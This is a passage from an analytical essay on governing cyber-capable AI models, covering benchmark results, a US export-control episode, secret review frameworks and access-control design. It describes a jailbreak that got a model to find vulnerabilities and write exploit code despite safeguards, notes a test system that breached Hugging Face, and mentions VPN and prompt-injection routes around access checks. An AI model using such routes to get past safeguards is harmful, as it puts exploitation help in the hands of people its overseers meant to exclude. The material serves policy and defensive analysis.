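The gap also depends on the task. On its *GLM-5.3* model page, Z.ai compares its August release with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

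| Test | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Exploits completed within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| Average score for harder exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Z.ai's model was about as good as the others at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into attacks. This favours defenders who use open models, since they can often repair a flaw without building a full exploit. However, all eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, so it may no longer separate strong models well.

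Z.ai published these results to promote its own model, but it also reported the tests its model lost. It states on its page that Fable 5 ran with a "fallback", which probably means that another model took over when safeguards blocked a request. If so, the results may understate what Fable 5 could do for an approved user.

Cost matters too, because attackers may run a model thousands of times. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work and cost roughly half as much to run. Lower prices also help defenders with small budgets, but attackers may benefit more because they can profit from one success among many cheap attempts, while defenders also have to pay people to check the model's findings and fix the flaws.

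### Does restricted access buy enough time?

The best argument for restricting powerful cyber models is that the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws in their systems before attackers get similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By then, its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

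Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws its models find. Users then have to install the patches, which can take a long time in hospitals and power stations that can't easily shut down. If a partner finds a thousand flaws and repairs a hundred, giving it a stronger model may add little. Money and staff for repairs could then do more good than wider access. Anthropic has taken a step towards this with a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security.

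Hugging Face's experience supports the objection that attackers ignore usage policies while defenders have to follow them. Attackers can ignore a policy, but they can't use a restricted model unless they get an account or steal its weights. The objection is therefore a better argument against safeguards on ordinary models than against restrictions on much stronger ones. The breach was also an unusual case because the intruder was a system being tested by its own developer, so checks on customers could not have stopped it.

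*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) offers another reason to check applicants' professional backgrounds. It argues that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb their profession's ethics. AI can give people the ability without that training. An identity check reveals little about an applicant's professional standards. Anthropic's requirement for accreditation or past work is a better test, although it will reject some self-taught researchers who would have used the model responsibly.

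Small organisations have the strongest complaint about access, because the first members of both companies' programmes were mostly large firms that already had security teams and could buy other help. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Products that return only patches or alerts can reach many of them at less risk, but do not replace independent testers.

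When vetted access is too slow or narrow, defenders have a good reason to switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. The developer of the hosted model then loses the chance to monitor the work and learn which safeguards are too strict.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce these drawbacks by relaxing safeguards on older models as open-weight models catch up. A developer could publish the tests it uses to compare its models with open-weight ones, and drop the extra checks for a task once an open-weight model performs it about as well. Z.ai's figures might already justify easing access for finding flaws while keeping stricter checks for building exploits.

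## Government export licences and review before release

Governments can limit who developers give their most capable models to. The US government now asks developers to voluntarily let it examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release, and it can also require them to get an export licence. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get one, and vetted testers and the public both lost access to two models overnight.

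### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order the president signed on 2 June covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not fall under it for being unusually good at designing pathogens. According to the text in the Federal Register, agencies had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

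The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help organisations such as banks and power companies strengthen their defences early.

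The 30 days come before the partners' early access, though people often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long that early access may last before the public gets the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft would have allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

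One advantage of classified benchmarks is that developers can't train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests they haven't seen. But outside testers can't repeat the tests or check whether the threshold is reasonable. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether to share them.

The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department could therefore require a licence ten days later without breaching the order, although doing so was hard to reconcile with the order's promise of a voluntary system.

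### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

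A letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving two of its AI models to any "foreign person", wherever they were, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in time, so it closed both models to everyone, including Americans.

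Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, but said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

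Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

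Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. It later tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one, because if a freely downloadable model can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 over this jailbreak did little to stop attackers. The government might still have feared that the jailbreak was a first step towards the model's more dangerous abilities.

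Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls still applied to Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, which helps explain the order.

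On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which made defenders' work harder. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for official tests.

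Some previous users of Mythos 5 did not regain access as soon as the controls ended. The law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other American and foreign partners.

### What the case does to incentives to report flaws

Amazon's researchers found a way past a model's safeguards, as testers are supposed to do. The result reached the government, which could act on it, but it is unclear how. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

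If a single narrow jailbreak can shut down a product worldwide, developers have a strong reason to keep outside testers away or bind them to secrecy. A critical report used to damage mainly their reputation, but now it could also cost them weeks of sales. Testers may also hesitate to publish. A researcher who finds a minor weakness in a model that hospitals use to fix their software might reasonably worry that disclosing it would do more harm than the weakness. Foreign researchers could also lose their own access by reporting a flaw.

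Rivals have an incentive to report flaws in a competitor's model to officials, because a report could get the model withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon had this motive, and as an investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from the shutdown, but another competitor might have no such stake.

The episode also gave developers a reason to find jailbreaks before others do. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where testers can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so testers who report one can expect officials to learn of it.

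A shared measure of severity could reduce the risk of overreaction. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the third, because it took little more than a request to fix some code. A combined score would help officials distinguish such a finding from one that unlocks most of a model's hacking abilities. However, the companies drafting the scale would have their own products scored on it, so an independent body should do the scoring. The government would not be required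 to follow the scale.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

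The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The requirement relies on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for making a Canadian hospital get a licence.

The department may also have skipped a required step. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 prescribes for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Even if that is generally true, it does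 not show that the department could rely on section 4817 without following its process.

The larger dispute is about what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might control.

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
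| Answers that help with cyberattacks | Foreign users who receive them | The letter named no particular kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has not traditionally treated cloud access as an export |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. For foreigners inside the United States, the letter depended on the deemed-export rule, which treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French tester in Boston received the weights of a controlled model, for example, the law would treat them as exported to France. The question is whether a tester who only sends the model a prompt and reads its answer receives any technology.

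The department's earlier statements suggest that remote access to a model does not by itself fall under the export rules. In 2016 it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the case points out. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website when it wrote to Anthropic.

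The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code with much effort, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

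The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation can be cheap, as Stanford's $500 training set for Alpaca showed. But it takes thousands of answers, and it produces a different model, not a copy of the original weights. The risk of distillation might justify controls on foreign customers who collect answers in bulk, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for an ordinary user abroad to ask one question.

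A control on dangerous answers would avoid some of these problems, because the user receives the answer. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover a working exploit. Such a control would affect security testers more than most users, because they try to make models produce such answers. An American tester who emailed an unpublished exploit to a colleague abroad might then also be exporting it.

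#### The First Amendment

The regulations exempt software and information that the public can already obtain freely. The Harvard essay describes this exemption as a way to protect First Amendment values and says Anthropic could plausibly have used it. The exemption is a better fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download, than for Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic has never published.

If the exemption doesn't apply, a court might have to decide whether a model's answers are speech that users have a constitutional right to receive. The nearest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor challenged export rules that stopped him from posting encryption programs online. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. No person writes a model's answer to exchange ideas, but the user still asks for information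 and receives it. Even if the First Amendment protects the answers, the government can restrict them for a sufficiently strong reason, and it would argue that national security is one.

### The lawsuit and the pending bill

No court has ruled on these issues. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026).

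Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The outcome shows that such orders are hard to challenge, because a control that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. The department can then use the same theory again.

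Congress could settle the main question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the letter argue that Congress would not need the bill if the department already had this power. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power an agency may already have.

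If the bill became law, the department would still have to decide which models to control. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put some models' weights on the public list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. Mayer Brown suggests the department could use a temporary category on that list to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers and testers could then find out in advance whether a model needed a licence.

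### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested a limited preview instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements and an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

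The request to OpenAI was not an order, so in principle the company could have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had effectively shut down a competitor's best models. OpenAI might have chosen a gradual release anyway, as it had for its specialised cyber models, but Altman's words suggest it would not have done so for GPT-5.6.

Security testers outside the chosen group had to wait at least 12 days. That delay is a minor inconvenience for one model, but it would be serious if repeated at every release, because developers now bring out new models every few weeks. Testers without early access would always be working on a model that the partners had already examined. The partners' findings might make the public version safer, but outsiders could not check them until later.

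### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but officials would not disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

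After officials met large technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. This would spare small developers and the researchers who rely on their models. The exemption is defensible while open-weight models are several months behind the best hosted ones in cybersecurity. If they caught up, it would be backwards, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model after a bad test result but not an open-weight one.

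Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. A company that has read the framework can prepare its tests and paperwork before a model is finished, while a smaller company that crosses the threshold unexpectedly might have to delay its launch to do the same work.

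Companies also did not know how to qualify as trusted partners, even though membership had become one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The term had already covered different groups. Lutnick's second letter had its own list of approved organisations, OpenAI had a separate group for GPT-5.6, and the executive order provides for partners chosen for each covered model. No public rule establishes whether a company on one list qualifies for another, or whether membership of a developer's own vetted programme counts.

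A small security firm therefore has no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal. The order says it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a firm that officials leave out would struggle to use it in court. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but these organisations mostly need defensive tools and can't replace independent firms that test the models.

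In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed the main uncertainties: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding the framework. As of early December 2026, no published US rule requires developers in general to get a licence before they release a model. But the government can send another is-informed letter, and outsiders can't read the criteria that might help a developer avoid one.

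### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". Conner wrote both its article and the October list of questions, so they are not independent assessments. The article argues that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor he or his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. These examples are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could easily detect such favouritism while the criteria and partner lists are secret.

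Some critics suspect that the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In August a California judge ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk in retaliation for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither decision establishes why the Commerce Department acted, but given this history, the department has good reason to publish its evidence.

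The administration argues that making a public rule can take months, while a model that helps people break into computers can do damage in days. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately and can be withdrawn once the company fixes the problem, as happened here. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

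Kessler named CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, as the office responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, because very strong safeguards might still be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model. Without CAISI's report, though, outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified closing the model.

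Some people outside the administration also take its concern seriously. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or be a disproportionate response, but that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken the same action. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Hendrix (2026) noted in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the letter.

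Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the government should use this power, not whether it should have it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and the lack of proportionate remedies. In the Amazon case, for example, officials could have required Anthropic to fix the filter by a deadline or suspend only the cybersecurity functions before they restricted the whole model.

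Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that the voluntary system is not entirely voluntary. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A developer of one of the strongest hosted models would be reckless to ignore that, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of its position. The term is an exaggeration for the many developers whose models are weaker or exempt.

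The secrecy also makes the system worse than an ordinary licence in some ways. An applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. No published rule gives developers of frontier models any of these protections. But the known delays have all been short, and there is no public record of the government permanently blocking a release.

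China has a more formal system. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the public a service that can influence public opinion. A February 2024 standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content and discrimination. Regulators publish lists of registered services. The Chinese rules are easier to read than the American framework, but they give the state much more control over what models may output. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can test a model privately without registering it.

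Members of Congress have proposed a clearer legal basis for the US government's powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to remain able to slow or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days. If that bill passed, a tester who privately reported a serious flaw might have only a week before the government knew about it. Developers would have less room to hide bad results, but testers would need to know whether the department might respond by closing the model.

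## How access controls enforce licence rules

A licence condition or export rule limits who uses a hosted model only if software can apply it to each request. In June, Anthropic had no reliable way to apply a rule about nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Rules about users' jobs, purposes and locations are similarly hard to apply, because software can check only the information it has.

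### From a written rule to a decision

Authentication checks that someone is who they claim to be, for example with a password or security key. Authorisation decides what that person may do. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a manual for US federal agencies, distinguishes between the two. For example, an analyst can log in successfully and still have no right to use a restricted model.

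Before software can authorise anyone, people have to translate the written policy into conditions a computer can test. In the rule "only verified staff may use the cyber model, and only for authorised work", "verified staff" can become a yes-or-no entry in a database, but "authorised work" is harder to translate because the authorisation may be a client's letter that isn't stored on any computer. Hu and colleagues warn that written policies are often too ambiguous to translate directly.

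One component holds each request while a second looks up the relevant facts, such as the user's job and the model's classification, and checks them against the rule to decide whether to allow it. The first component then lets the request through or blocks it. Even a well-written rule can lead to the wrong decision if the facts are missing or out of date.

### Roles, attributes and continued checks

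In role-based control, a person's permissions depend on their job. An administrator decides which models a penetration tester may use and then gives that role to the right people. This is easy to understand and works well when access depends only on the job. But if access also depends on two categories of nationality, three tiers and four models, the administrator might need 24 versions of each role, a problem Hu and colleagues call "role explosion".

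Attribute-based control avoids this problem by checking facts about the user, the model, the action and the setting when a request arrives. One rule can cover every analyst, including people the firm hires later. The manual's examples include nationality and US-person status for users, and time, location and threat level for settings. However, someone has to keep all these facts current. The system also has to log names, because a record that "a verified US person" sent a prompt doesn't identify who misused the model.

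OpenAI's Daybreak programme combines the two methods. In ChatGPT, a company's administrator turns on access for particular roles, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. Through the API, several facts have to match:

- OpenAI has approved the company for the tier and the model
- the company has enabled the tier for the project
- the key belongs to that project
- the request asks for the tier, where the model requires this

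For GPT-6 Cyber, the request normally also has to come from an internet address on an approved list.

Leaving the tier out of an API request can distort a test. On earlier models, such a request got the most permissive tier available to the user, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards it gets the standard safeguards, according to OpenAI. A tester who ran an old script that named no tier on both kinds of model might wrongly conclude that the newer one was more cautious.

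Role and attribute checks usually happen before access begins, while usage control also keeps checking during access. In the best-known version, which Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, the system can end a session when a fact it relies on changes. Use can also change these facts, as when each download reduces a user's allowance. Continued checking suits AI agents, which may keep working for hours after someone approves their first request.

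OpenAI applies the same idea to some dangerous requests. According to its *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and cancel the answer if those checks fail. It also tracks high-risk requests from each organisation. An organisation that makes them repeatedly receives an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. A red team could therefore lose access halfway through a study even if all its members had permission at the start.

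### The rule for one request

For a restricted hosted model, the various permissions combine into one rule: allow a request only if the contract, the user's tier, the government licence and the usage policy all permit it. In logical notation, this is:

**Allow = C ∧ T ∧ G ∧ U**

Each letter stands for one of the four permissions and is either true or false. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false value blocks the request. G is also true if the request needs no government licence.

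The provider also has to decide what to do when it lacks a fact that a rule depends on. For an export rule, the cautious choice is to refuse, because serving the wrong person could break the law. For a usage policy, providers mostly allow a request unless they detect a problem, because they can't verify most people's purposes and would otherwise have to refuse almost everyone.

Suppose a security firm has 40 analysts who all want to use a restricted model. Of these, 32 are US persons, 25 have passed the checks for the tier, and 20 meet both conditions. Five of those 20 use a shared key that does not identify individual users, while everyone else has their own log-in. The firm's contract is in order and the planned work complies with the usage policy.

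| Analysts | Number | US-person rule in force | Rule lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US persons with their own log-ins | 15 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Verified US persons using the shared key | 5 | Refused | Refused |
| Verified, but not US persons | 5 | Refused | Allowed |
| US persons who are not verified | 12 | Refused | Refused |
| Neither | 3 | Refused | Refused |
| **Total allowed** | **40** | **15** | **20** |

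The provider can serve 15 analysts while the export rule applies. The five on the shared key meet every condition, but they are blocked because the provider can't tell whether the person asking has passed the checks for the tier. If the government lifts the rule, the five verified foreign analysts gain access and the total rises to 20, but the five on the shared key remain blocked.

Giving those five their own log-ins would raise the totals to 20 with the rule and 25 without it. The provider could instead accept the firm's written promise that only verified US persons use the key, but it would then rely on the firm's honesty and record-keeping.

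If the provider has never collected anyone's nationality, it can't safely serve any of the 40 while the rule applies. Anthropic was in much the same position in June. In that position, the number of foreign users has little effect on how many people lose access, because the provider can't tell which users are foreign.

### Missing facts about nationality and purpose

An identity check doesn't necessarily establish nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, national identity cards and driver's licences as accepted documents, and a driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic asks for verification only in certain cases, so it has no documents for many users.

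North Dakota State University's *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?* explains to staff that "US person" under US export rules includes citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people. A green-card holder with an Indian passport is therefore a US person, and software that checked only the passport would wrongly refuse them.

Other laws define "U.S. person" differently. CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* reproduces a Justice Department regulation that counts anyone in the United States as a U.S. person, even a citizen of a "country of concern". If the firm in the example had taken its figure of 32 from records kept for that regulation, some of the 15 analysts with access might be foreign persons under the export rules. A database therefore needs to record which law's definition it uses.

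Developers could enforce a nationality rule by asking every user for proof of citizenship or immigration status, but they would then hold sensitive records about hundreds of millions of people for an order that may never come. Asking only the members of vetted programmes would be more proportionate. These members already prove their identity, and with proof of status they could keep their access if another order shut out foreign users.

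Business accounts have a further gap, because the ID check OpenAI introduced for API customers verified the organisation but not each user, according to an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025).

An applicant's purpose is even harder to establish than their nationality, because no document proves what someone will do. OpenAI requires businesses that join its cyber programme to guarantee that their applications are true, and treats false information as a material breach of contract. This gives OpenAI grounds to act once it discovers a lie, but doesn't help it detect one. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the programme's checks are not expected to prevent all misuse.

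A provider could get better evidence by asking for the client's written authorisation, including the systems and dates it covers. Software could then stop an agent from attacking any server not listed there. This would work for attacks on named machines but not for requests to find flaws in pasted code, which may not show who owns it or where it runs.

### Shared keys, resellers and agents

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request. It identifies an account or project, and anyone who has it can use it. OpenAI's contract for its cyber programme lets OpenAI approve keys and named users, forbids members to share either with third parties, and makes members responsible for everything done with them. But if ten employees use one approved key, the provider can't tell them apart unless their employer also sends information that identifies each user.

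OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses add a "safety identifier" to each request. This code stays the same for each end user, and businesses are supposed to scramble any email address or staff number used to create it. OpenAI can then link one person's requests and block that person without blocking the whole organisation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary service that sends such codes to several providers without identifying the user.

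These codes protect privacy, but they don't show whether an analyst's nationality meets an export rule. The firm itself would have to check each analyst before forwarding the request, and keep a log linking the code to a name.

Testers still have good reason to use separate codes. A company that sends its red team's prompts through the same account as its customer-service chatbot could lose the chatbot if OpenAI blocks the account. A separate code for each tester can limit the damage, although OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual code.

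Resellers stand between the provider and the user. In April 2026, Botcrawl reported that OpenAI had warned it might limit its more permissive models on outside platforms, where it can see less directly who is using a model, in what environment and for what purpose. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval.

Software can also send requests to a controlled model without anyone noticing. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies had to check internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes prompts to a controlled model, as well as direct log-ins. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check model aliases and fallback settings. For example, a coding tool set to use "the latest Claude model" could send a foreign employee's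 request to a controlled model that neither the employee nor the company had chosen.

Hu and colleagues say software can be a user, but must act for a person or organisation with the authority to do what it does. The simplest way to apply this to an AI agent is to give it no more permission than the person it is working for. This is harder when an agent works for a group. The agent might use a restricted model for an approved analyst, save the answer in its notes, and later repeat it to a colleague who has no access.

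The safest rule for a shared agent is to allow only what every member of the group may do. Under that rule, an agent serving all 40 analysts in the worked example could not use the restricted model. The firm would have to run a separate agent for the approved analysts and keep its notes away from the others. Even then, a prompt injection could make the agent send a harmful request that passes the access checks, because it would use a valid key and be sent on behalf of an approved person.

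### What location checks establish

Providers usually estimate a user's location from their internet address. This is a reasonable way to apply terms that exclude a country, though a user can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from somewhere else.

A location check is a poor way to apply an export rule that depends on who the user is. A Canadian analyst on a work visa in Chicago would pass a US location check, while an American visiting Toronto would fail it. Under the June order, the provider would have needed a licence to serve the Canadian but not the American.

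OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from a list of approved network addresses. This makes a stolen key much less useful, because the thief would also have to send requests through the licensed firm's network. The list doesn't identify which employee is making a request. A tester's key may also stop working at a client's office until the tester connects through their employer's network.

### Gates on downloads

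A developer that publishes weights can still check people before letting them download the files. Hugging Face lets owners gate a model or dataset so that people must log in and request access. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their username and email address gets the files immediately. Owners can instead review each request themselves.

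Owners can also ask for an applicant's employer, country and intended use. Applicants supply these answers themselves, so a drop-down list of countries ensures that they name a real country but doesn't verify that it is theirs. *Gated Models*, a forum post from a group that hosts medical models, describes using the form to ask for proof of valid ethics training.

If the form requires applicants to accept a licence, the owner also gets a record of who agreed and when. Hugging Face approves individuals, not organisations, so each of the 40 analysts would need their own approval to download the files from the site.

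The owner can withdraw access at any time without notice, but this stops only later downloads. *Deploy gated model*, from the cloud company Exoscale, describes how Exoscale uses a customer's Hugging Face access code to import a model, then runs its own stored copy. If the owner later withdrew the customer's access, that copy would keep working unless someone deleted it.

A developer could keep more control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware. But testers could then no longer freely inspect or change the weights, which is much of what makes open weights useful for security research.

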